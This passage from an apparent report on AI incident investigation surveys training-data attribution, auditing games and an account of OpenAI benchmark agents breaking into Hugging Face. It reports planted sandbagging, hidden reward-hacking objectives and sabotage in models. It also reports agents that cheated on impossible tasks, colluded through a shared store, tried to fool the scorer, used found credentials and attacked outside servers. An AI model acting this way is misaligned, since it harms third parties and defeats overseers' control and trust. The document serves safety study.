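Xiao and Aranguri's investigation included retraining. They found that OLMo 2, after preference training, would sometimes comply with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Before preference training, the model almost never did. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it resembles a real incident more closely than most experiments do.

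To find the cause, they took prompts that triggered the behaviour and recorded the earlier checkpoint's average activations on a harmful answer and on a harmless one. The average difference between the two gave a direction, v. They did the same for each of the 378,341 pairs in the preference data, subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one to get d. Each pair's score was the similarity between the two directions:

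score = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

They then removed the highest-scoring pairs, repeated the preference training, and measured how often the new model complied. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs by a gradient method, by a language model's toxicity ratings of the answers, and at random. With nothing removed, the model complied 7.63 percent of the time.

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
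|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |

Many of the highest-scoring pairs were clearly mislabelled. The request was harmful, but the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the labels on 30,000 pairs instead of removing them, compliance fell to 1.66 percent, but the model also got slightly worse at maths.

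This is about as close as published research comes to finding a behaviour's source in real training data, but the most effective removal took out 8 percent of the dataset and still left more than a third of the behaviour. The random removals produced rates from 6.67 to 8.18 percent, which gives some idea of the noise. The paper's error margins reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

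The toxicity rating worked best with 3,000 pairs removed, and the activation method with 30,000. Disagreements like this could let a company with a stake in the answer choose whichever method supports its claim about the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could do this. An investigator should choose the method before seeing the results, or report results from several.

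Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 using activations and about $320 using the gradient method. Retraining is the main expense, and Xiao and Aranguri studied only one behaviour because every test required another training run. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its results by retraining, or roughly $14,000 at the hourly price Xiao and Aranguri assume. Repeating a leading model's entire training would cost far more.

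Retraining can miss causes in the same way as the reruns with the memo and the empty list. If two groups of examples would each have taught the model the habit alone, removing only one of them won't stop the model from learning it.

### When no example is to blame

Blank and colleagues used the activation method to remove up to 60,000 of the about 260,000 preference pairs, but OLMo 3's sycophancy barely changed. When they searched the data, they found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the model did not give in to a false correction in any of them.

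The sycophancy came from the choice of models used to write the answers. For about half the pairs, the developers had used a large Qwen model to write the accepted answers and a very small one to write the rejected answers, expecting the student to learn from the difference in quality. But the large model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35 percent of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the accepted and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

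Each pair looked harmless, so an investigator could have read every pair and found nothing. But the swap shows that the choice of the two models was a cause. Xiao and Aranguri had a similar result with OLMo 2, whose preference data came from 20 different models. Removing every pair from the four most suspect sources cut harmful compliance to as little as 1.17 percent, lower than any removal of individually chosen pairs achieved. It therefore makes sense to test whole sources of data as well as single examples.

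Subliminal learning is a stranger version of the same problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. That may be right for open models, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which the 2026 paper leaves out because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

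Other data can affect behaviour far beyond its subject. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers explained it through a sparse autoencoder feature that they associated with a toxic persona. On this account, the insecure code strengthened a character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

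*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports that account. Steering Google's Gemma 3 27B along one such feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most strongly. The documents came from OLMo's training data, not Gemma's, and a document that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it. The search is therefore better evidence of the kind of text involved than of where Gemma's persona came from.

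Individual fine-tuning examples still matter. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and that training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model worse than training on all of them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that influence scores could identify data that raised or lowered misalignment, but didn't show why it had that effect. The researchers suspected that wrong and confident advice did the most harm, but filtering the data by those qualities was less effective than filtering by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models.

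Even if an investigator found the fine-tuning data that set off the behaviour, part of the cause could lie in pretraining, perhaps in millions of documents. Anthropic may have failed to find a single root cause for Mythos 5's faulty reasoning because there wasn't one, not because it searched poorly.

### When the model produces its own data

In reinforcement learning, the training data are the model's own attempts, which researchers call rollouts. An attempt at step 100 changes the weights, which changes the attempts at step 101 and all later ones. Removing one attempt would therefore change the later data, but the influence formula assumes that the rest of the data stay the same. *RL-IF* (2026) tries to track influence that spreads this way. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to filter attempts before the model trains on them. A filter can improve training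 on average while being wrong about many individual attempts, so its success doesn't show that an investigator could rely on the attribution scores.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested several existing methods on a behaviour with a known cause. A short round of fine-tuning first taught a small model to associate the made-up word "frobnitz" with the answer "QZXBT". The model then received extra reward for some of the attempts that contained QZXBT during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. The methods had to identify the attempts that had earned the extra reward.

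The methods did four to five times better than chance, but Nautiyal got similar results by ranking training steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about QZXBT. The methods had mostly found the steps at which the model was learning something. Within the first 200 steps, none did noticeably better than picking at random, partly because this test gave every attempt in a step the same score.

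A finer test scored each attempt separately, after correcting for the text's fluency. On one checkpoint, a standard method scored 0.62 with one batch of attempts and 0.53 with another, where 0.5 is chance. An investigator who ran it once could have reported a finding or nothing, depending on the batch. Nautiyal had to generate new attempts for this test because the training logs contained only hashes of the originals, so a developer that wants to trace a behaviour later needs to save the text itself.

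Retraining produced much clearer results. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, leaving out the attempts with extra reward cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen attempts had no effect. The study covers only one small model and an artificial trigger, so the methods might do better elsewhere, although behaviours learned in real training are unlikely to be easier to trace than one tied to a nonsense word.

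### When the cause is a reward

A model can also learn a bad habit in reinforcement learning because the scoring favours the wrong attempts, even when there is no fault in the tasks or the attempts. That seems to have happened with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals to score answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

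An invented example shows how. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer wins. If user ratings make up 30 percent of the total, it narrowly loses:

honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Both answers are unchanged, and the main signal still rates the honest one higher. Searching the text of the attempts would miss the cause, which is in the numbers 0.7 and 0.3.

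OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and described no retraining to test it. The update also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory, among other things. OpenAI suspects that the changes caused the behaviour in combination, so testing them one at a time might not be enough. Testing every combination of just the three named changes would take eight training runs.

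Later work suggests that user approval is a weaker pressure towards flattery than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, across three collections of human preferences, people favoured validating answers slightly on average. Ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT may differ from those collections.

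OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. OpenAI then compared attempts at the same training tasks that mentioned the creatures with attempts that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the attempts with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

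The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, where mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI found many such mentions in the examples it used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5, and suggests that later models learned the habit partly from earlier models' output. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it mentioned goblins even though it never had the Nerdy setting. An investigator who looked only at GPT-5.5's rewards could have missed where the habit started.

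Comparing attempts at the same task gives good evidence of what the reward favoured, because the task is held fixed. But OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model with only that reward removed. It removed the reward and also filtered the creatures out of the data, which is a sensible fix but can't show how much each contributed. Searching was also easier because OpenAI was looking for a word, which a computer can count.

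The shop's developer would have to look for something less distinctive. Perhaps the tools in its training tasks sometimes failed and returned nothing, and the agent was rewarded only for finishing the job. Accepting an empty list would then have scored better than stopping to ask about it. The developer could use a classifier to find attempts with empty results, then compare the rewards when the agent questioned the result and when it carried on. If carrying on consistently scored higher, the reward would be a likely cause. To confirm this, the developer would have to correct the reward and repeat the reinforcement learning, which it is unlikely to do for an incident involving only 412 furniture customers.

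## Blind tests of auditors on models with planted behaviours

An investigator who tells a court why an agent deleted 412 records should expect the other side to ask how often such explanations are wrong. Real incidents rarely provide an error rate, because nobody knows the true cause for certain and explanations can't be checked against it. Researchers therefore create the fault themselves, so that they know the cause. In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a blue team examines the model without knowing what the red team did.

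These games are the main source of error rates for auditing methods. Auditors can miss a fault or report one that doesn't exist, but a game in which every model is faulty measures only the misses.

### Finding a planted behaviour

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) that several later games build on. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one model are too few for a useful error rate, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

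Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test they could repeat, so they replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for it to examine. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that showed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways.

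The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing. In most of the 13 set-ups, it also had one extra tool. Some of these tools were ways to get unguarded text from the model. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model wrote the user's next message, and with text completion, it continued plain text outside any chat. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

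| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of those three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in conversation | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

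Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the agent's average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, and nobody knows which group a real misbehaving model would resemble.

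### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence when tested alone and still not help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it had text completion without the second model, the agent never tried the tool.

Other tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models claim to have faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

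The agent could also have the right evidence and not understand it. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. Still, the accuracy of a probe or an autoencoder in its own tests is a poor predictor of how often an investigator using it will reach the right conclusion.

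Anthropic had earlier built three auditing agents, described in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). One held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and 88 percent of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third investigated models more freely, which is closer to an investigator's job, and did much worse. An unofficial summary of the paper puts this agent's success rate at 13 percent, or 42 percent when the researchers pooled many investigations.

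### Whether an auditor has to see inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send inputs and read outputs. At the time, outside auditors of leading models could mostly do only that. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the result of an audit depends on which ones the auditor thinks to try. A finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Queries also reveal little about where a fault came from.

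With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, examine its activations, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues put training data, documentation and the company's own test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which helps an auditor trace a problem to its source. (Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the training data as part of white-box access.)

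*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, mainly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, whatever is going on inside it.

The best tools in AuditBench needed no access to the model's internals, which seems to count against Casper and colleagues' position. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and a third answered as though it knew the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret. With prefilling or user sampling, which are black-box methods, it guessed correctly more than 90 percent of the time for the coded-instruction and user-gender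 models. White-box tools usually helped too, but less.

These methods are black-box only under a broad definition, which Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge includes more than standard access. Many customers can't write the start of a hosted model's answer, let alone have the model write the user's side of the conversation. For a business like the furniture shop, the relevant figure from AuditBench may be the 35.5 percent for ordinary chat.

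Black-box methods also did badly when the red team worked harder to defeat them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute in which the red team trained some models to score below their real ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying deception probes, but could not reliably identify these models. In a second phase the blue team could also train the models, and training on a single correct worked answer restored every sandbagging model to full performance.

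This supports counting fine-tuning as white-box access, as Casper and colleagues do. It also weakens the argument that black-box results reflect how models behave in practice. The blue team saw exactly how the models behaved under test, but the models behaved differently when someone supplied the password.

So Casper and colleagues seem right that an auditor with more access can run more of the tests that matter, even though the interpretability tools they hoped for have often performed worse than clever prompting. Neither AuditBench nor the secret-knowledge experiments tested outside-the-box access, which is probably the kind an investigator would need most when trying to find out where a behaviour came from.

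### Accusing a clean model

AuditBench's success rates don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The agent must also name ten behaviours every time, so it would name ten even for a clean model. Clean models are hard to find, because Llama already had quirks before anyone planted a behaviour. Some of the guesses scored as wrong could therefore have been true.

Cywiński and colleagues included a control in which they showed the auditor the same kind of white-box evidence, extracted from the original model, which had no secret. This evidence generally didn't help, and sometimes the auditor did worse than with no evidence. Irrelevant output from a tool can therefore mislead an auditor. The control doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a secret in a model that has none, because the auditor always had to guess something.

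The sandbagging game directly tested whether auditors would raise false alarms. Three of its five models were benign, but the red team had given them harmless oddities to make them look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues report that in the first phase the blue team flagged all three and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training sometimes also raised the scores of benign models, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

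Anthropic's own auditors did far better in an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to evade an audit, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits read the agent's reports. Within two hours, he classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 3 percent of the time.

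The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but left it out of the overall report on the other two, whose average scores were similar to those of the benign models. The researcher caught those two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Anyone with thousands of transcripts from an incident should probably read the highest-scoring ones too before trusting an average or a summary.

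Neither game included enough benign models to give a usable false alarm rate. If auditors clear two benign models out of two, their underlying false alarm rate could still be as high as 78 percent (at 95 percent confidence, since 0.22² ≈ 0.05). If they flag three out of three, it could be as low as 37 percent (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The two results are compatible with the same underlying rate, although the rates probably differed because the games differed so much in difficulty. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate error rates from one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice game.

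### Auditing a record of finished work

In these games, the auditor could question the model. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), auditors instead started from records of finished work, as incident investigators usually do. A human researcher, playing a misaligned AI, carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach a wrong conclusion.

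Each of the 25 auditors examined one to ten of these records, for 104 audits in total. For each record, they had the code, the results, the final report, a log of file changes and commands, and two AI-written audits. They could also rerun code or do new experiments. After 90 minutes of work on a record, they gave a probability that it was sabotaged and up to five guesses about how.

A randomly chosen audit of sabotaged work gave a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen audit of honest work only 59 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent, and the 95 percent interval runs from 37 to 77. If auditors had flagged every record they thought at least 54 percent likely to be sabotaged, they would have caught 51 percent of the sabotaged ones and wrongly flagged 31 percent of the honest ones. A flag like that is weak evidence. If a record was equally likely to be honest or sabotaged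 beforehand, the flag raises the probability of sabotage only to:

0.51 / (0.51 + 0.31) ≈ 0.62

When sabotage is rare, nearly all flagged records are false positives. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of records were sabotaged, only about 1.6 percent of the records flagged at a similar threshold would be sabotaged.

Auditors did even worse at explaining what was wrong. They fully identified a flaw, meaning their proposed fix would have dealt with it, in 17 percent of opportunities. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor made even a partial identification. In one record, four of the five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, but none found the other two major ones. The shop's investigator could likewise stop at the scaffold bug and miss other flaws.

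Although they couldn't run experiments, AI auditors probably did somewhat better than people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8 percent of the flaws, against an average of 17.4 percent for people, but the sample is small and the difference could be chance. People and models found different flaws, so pooling their reports would help if someone could tell which diagnoses were right. That may be difficult, because auditors often gave the correct fix a low probability and listed it beside wrong ones.

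One person produced all the sabotage and knew the honest results beforehand, so these figures may not hold for other saboteurs. They are still a reason to be cautious about what an expert concludes from 90 minutes with a full record.

### How much carries over to incidents

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find inside a model than natural ones because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated chat data, which made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the secret-word model.

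In another way, the investigator's job is easier. Much of the agent's trouble in AuditBench came from having to think of the right hypothesis among countless others, and an investigator who starts from a known act has far fewer to consider. But the games don't test whether an investigator can then decide among several plausible causes that may have acted together.

Sheshadri and colleagues carried out a small, unplanned investigation that is closer to a real one, because nobody had planted the behaviour. While checking 11,060 of the agent's transcripts, they found that some of the models continued past the end of an answer and wrote a reply from an imaginary user. Almost all the affected transcripts came from models given one kind of training against confession. In about 11 percent of the examples for that training, a user's message appeared where the model's answer should have been. After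 they corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of responses with an invented reply fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent in the worst-affected model.

That is a convincing causal finding about a fault that arose by accident. But the researchers had all the training data and were able to retrain the model, and the fault appeared so often that they could easily verify a fix. Their scan also flagged other odd behaviours, which they couldn't reliably reproduce in about 17,000 further attempts. A single deletion in a furniture shop could easily be just as hard to reproduce.

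### A blind test for investigators

The study by Shenoy and colleagues is fairly close to a blind test of incident investigation, but its auditors had to work out whether anything was wrong, and the culprit was a person. Benchmarks for finding the decisive step in a failed run start from a known failure, but naming a step is enough for a correct answer. A fuller test would start with a known harm and score investigators on whether they identify its causes.

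The organisers could build a sandboxed copy of the furniture shop's systems and plant different combinations of possible causes, such as the scaffold bug, the out-of-date memo, a prompt injection and a model trained to accept empty results. They would run the agent many times and keep the runs in which protected records disappeared.

Planting something doesn't make it the cause of a particular deletion, so the organisers would have to establish the true answer for each run. They have an advantage over any real investigator here, because they can save the random draws and control the server so that a run repeats exactly. They could then remove the planted causes singly and in combination, and see which removals prevent the deletion. (Once an edit changes the text, the same draws apply to different words, so even this depends on a convention about what counts as the same run.)

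The selection of cases matters as much as their number. Some should contain a decoy, such as a real bug that didn't affect the outcome, and some should have two causes that could each have produced the incident alone. In others, the model should not have caused the incident, perhaps because an employee deleted the records with the agent's password. These cases would show how often investigators wrongly blame a model.

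The organisers would assign teams at random to different levels of access. One team might have only the records, another could also rerun the agent, and others could examine activations or training data as well. Each team would give a probability for every candidate cause before seeing the answer. A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better:

score = average of (p − y)²

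Here p is the probability the team gave to a possible cause, and y is 1 if it was a cause and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose the bug alone caused a deletion. A team that gave 90 percent to the bug, 20 percent to the model's training and 10 percent to a prompt injection would score 0.02. A team that was certain the training was the only cause would score 0.67. Under AuditBench's rule of ten guesses, both teams could have passed by including the bug on their lists.

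The organisers could also apply each team's proposed fix and rerun the agent. It would be worth having a referee rate how legible each team's evidence is, as Taylor and colleagues did for the blue team.

Such a test would need many cases. If investigators wrongly blamed an innocent model 20 percent of the time, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points would take about:

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1² ≈ 61

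That is 61 cases with an innocent model, in addition to the others. At 90 minutes each, one person could finish these 61 in about 92 hours. But METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Human teams could never do enough investigations of that length, so AI investigators would have to take most of the cases, and the error rate would be that of the AI investigators.

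## Investigations from records alone: the Hugging Face incident and traces on the public web

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why hundreds of its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had more than a thousand transcripts and used AI agents to do most of the reading, but they could not rerun the model that had produced most of the transcripts.

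### How the agents reached Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw does not let an attacker reach the flag.

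Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could all fetch software packages from one shared store, and on 8 July some began to leave messages for each other there. Within hours, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board. But they had read the benchmark's paper, so they expected a second model to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

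The agents spent the next few days trying to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 took part. Most stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the outside researchers couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI, after an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI's agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Neither company could have reconstructed the whole incident alone, because Hugging Face had the traces of the attack and OpenAI had the transcripts.

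### Seven questions and six days

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe both what they found and how they found it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

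1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for public use?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute?

The first six resemble questions in METR's July framework for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

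The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice in August. The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

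### Finding out what was missing

The first transcripts gave a much less complete picture. OpenAI supplied about 80 and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the known intrusion. A set chosen this way tends to confirm what the company already knows, because it excludes transcripts without familiar signs.

Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced 25 percent. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated the true share at about 30 percent.

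The team was willing to publish with this limitation clearly stated, but OpenAI instead ran a simpler and broader search for any ExploitGym transcript from those dates that mentioned the board's location. The search returned 1,196 transcripts. The team then repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages, and an AI agent found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the likely author of six more. This result of 99 out of 100 gives a 95 percent interval of about 95 to almost 100 percent for the share of messages whose authors are in the set. The share of activity in the set is a little lower, at just over 90 percent, because some transcripts end early or have gaps.

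The extra transcripts changed the findings. In Dwarkesh's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says the team could not tell before the third visit whether the agents' talk of "holds" and "vetoes" had any effect or was only play-acting. With nearly all the transcripts, the team could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to those that carried it out. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in a project, was an agent's name.

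This test is convincing and takes little effort, and other investigators should copy it. But it measures completeness only against the main board. The agents also communicated through other parts of the software store and through outside services, and the team didn't carefully check OpenAI's estimate that the main board held at least 95 percent of the messages in the store.

The copy of the board also dates from 20 July. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The team found agents that had tried to delete or edit messages but none that had succeeded. It had no transcripts from the few days before OpenAI made the copy.

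### Putting events in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. Without those, nobody could tell which agent had copied an idea from which. The team therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date. They then estimated the times in between by counting entries in the transcript:

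t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of those steps before the action in question. If an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again at 14:30, with 60 steps between, the formula gives 14:10 for the 20th step. That estimate would be badly wrong if the agent had spent 25 of those minutes waiting for one command to finish.

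The team tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. But most of the tests were easy, because known times tend to come in clusters. OpenAI also supplied true times for 20 actions, half of them between known times, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

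The times are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face after one of them announced a way in, but they may not be accurate enough to show which agent invented something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose method spread on the board, though the team acknowledges that the times could be wrong.

### Why the agents attacked

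In July, the usual explanation was that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that they were searching for them in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

Part of the evidence comes from the agents' stated reasons. The team had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and label every motive they found, allowing several per agent.

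| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30. The team didn't have time to check these labels in detail. It says the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might read another agent's attempt in order to learn how the scorer had treated it.

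The order of events is better evidence than the labels. The agents could already compute any flag days before the attack, and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen answer would have been of little use to them. This evidence doesn't depend on whether their chains of thought were faithful. It makes the revised explanation more likely than the original one, but 89 agents were interested in solutions or other attempts, so the July account had some basis, though it was incomplete.

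The busiest hour also came after the attack had begun, so the table mostly covers agents that joined in. The search for credentials started earlier, when the agent that founded the board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks and asked whether anyone could access it.

The agents' reasoning shows more clearly that they recognised the attack as off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back from particular steps on ethical grounds, but this rarely made much difference. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did. The agents often wrote about evading automated checks but rarely about hiding anything from people.

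### What 1,200 parallel runs can replace

The natural test of the revised explanation would be to rerun the agents after telling them that the scorer checks only the flag. If they then submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone, concern about the scorer would be a likely cause. Nobody could run this test on the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to research after the incident. The team could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5 percent, but a result from Sol would have been weak evidence about the internal model.

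Many agents were attempting similar tasks at once, which partly makes up for this. A different agent had founded another message board that was active about five hours before the main one, so removing the main board's founder would probably not have prevented the agents from communicating. In failure-attribution benchmarks, the task is to identify a single decisive step. This incident may not have had one, because another agent could have made almost any of the discoveries a few hours later.

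The parallel runs also help with the seventh question. Cotra told Dwarkesh that the overwhelming majority of agents active on the board had impossible tasks. Suppose that the figure was 90 percent, and that 35 percent of all agents had such tasks. An agent with an impossible task would then have been about 17 times as likely to be active there as one with a possible task:

(0.90 / 0.35) / (0.10 / 0.65) ≈ 17

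The agents didn't choose their tasks, so this comparison is closer to an experiment than most evidence from logs. But some of the difference could be because agents whose tasks were possible finished sooner and had less time to find the board.

It is less clear whether the hacking theme mattered. Cotra thinks the impossibility of the tasks mattered more, and points to a case in OpenAI's report in which an agent given a broken biology task also escaped its sandbox and cheated. That case is suggestive, but she acknowledges that settling the question would require reruns with other kinds of impossible tasks.

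### Agents that read other agents' transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. If they averaged three million, one person would need about 150 hours to read each one, and close to a century of full-time work to read all 1,300. The team gave most of this work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subagents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

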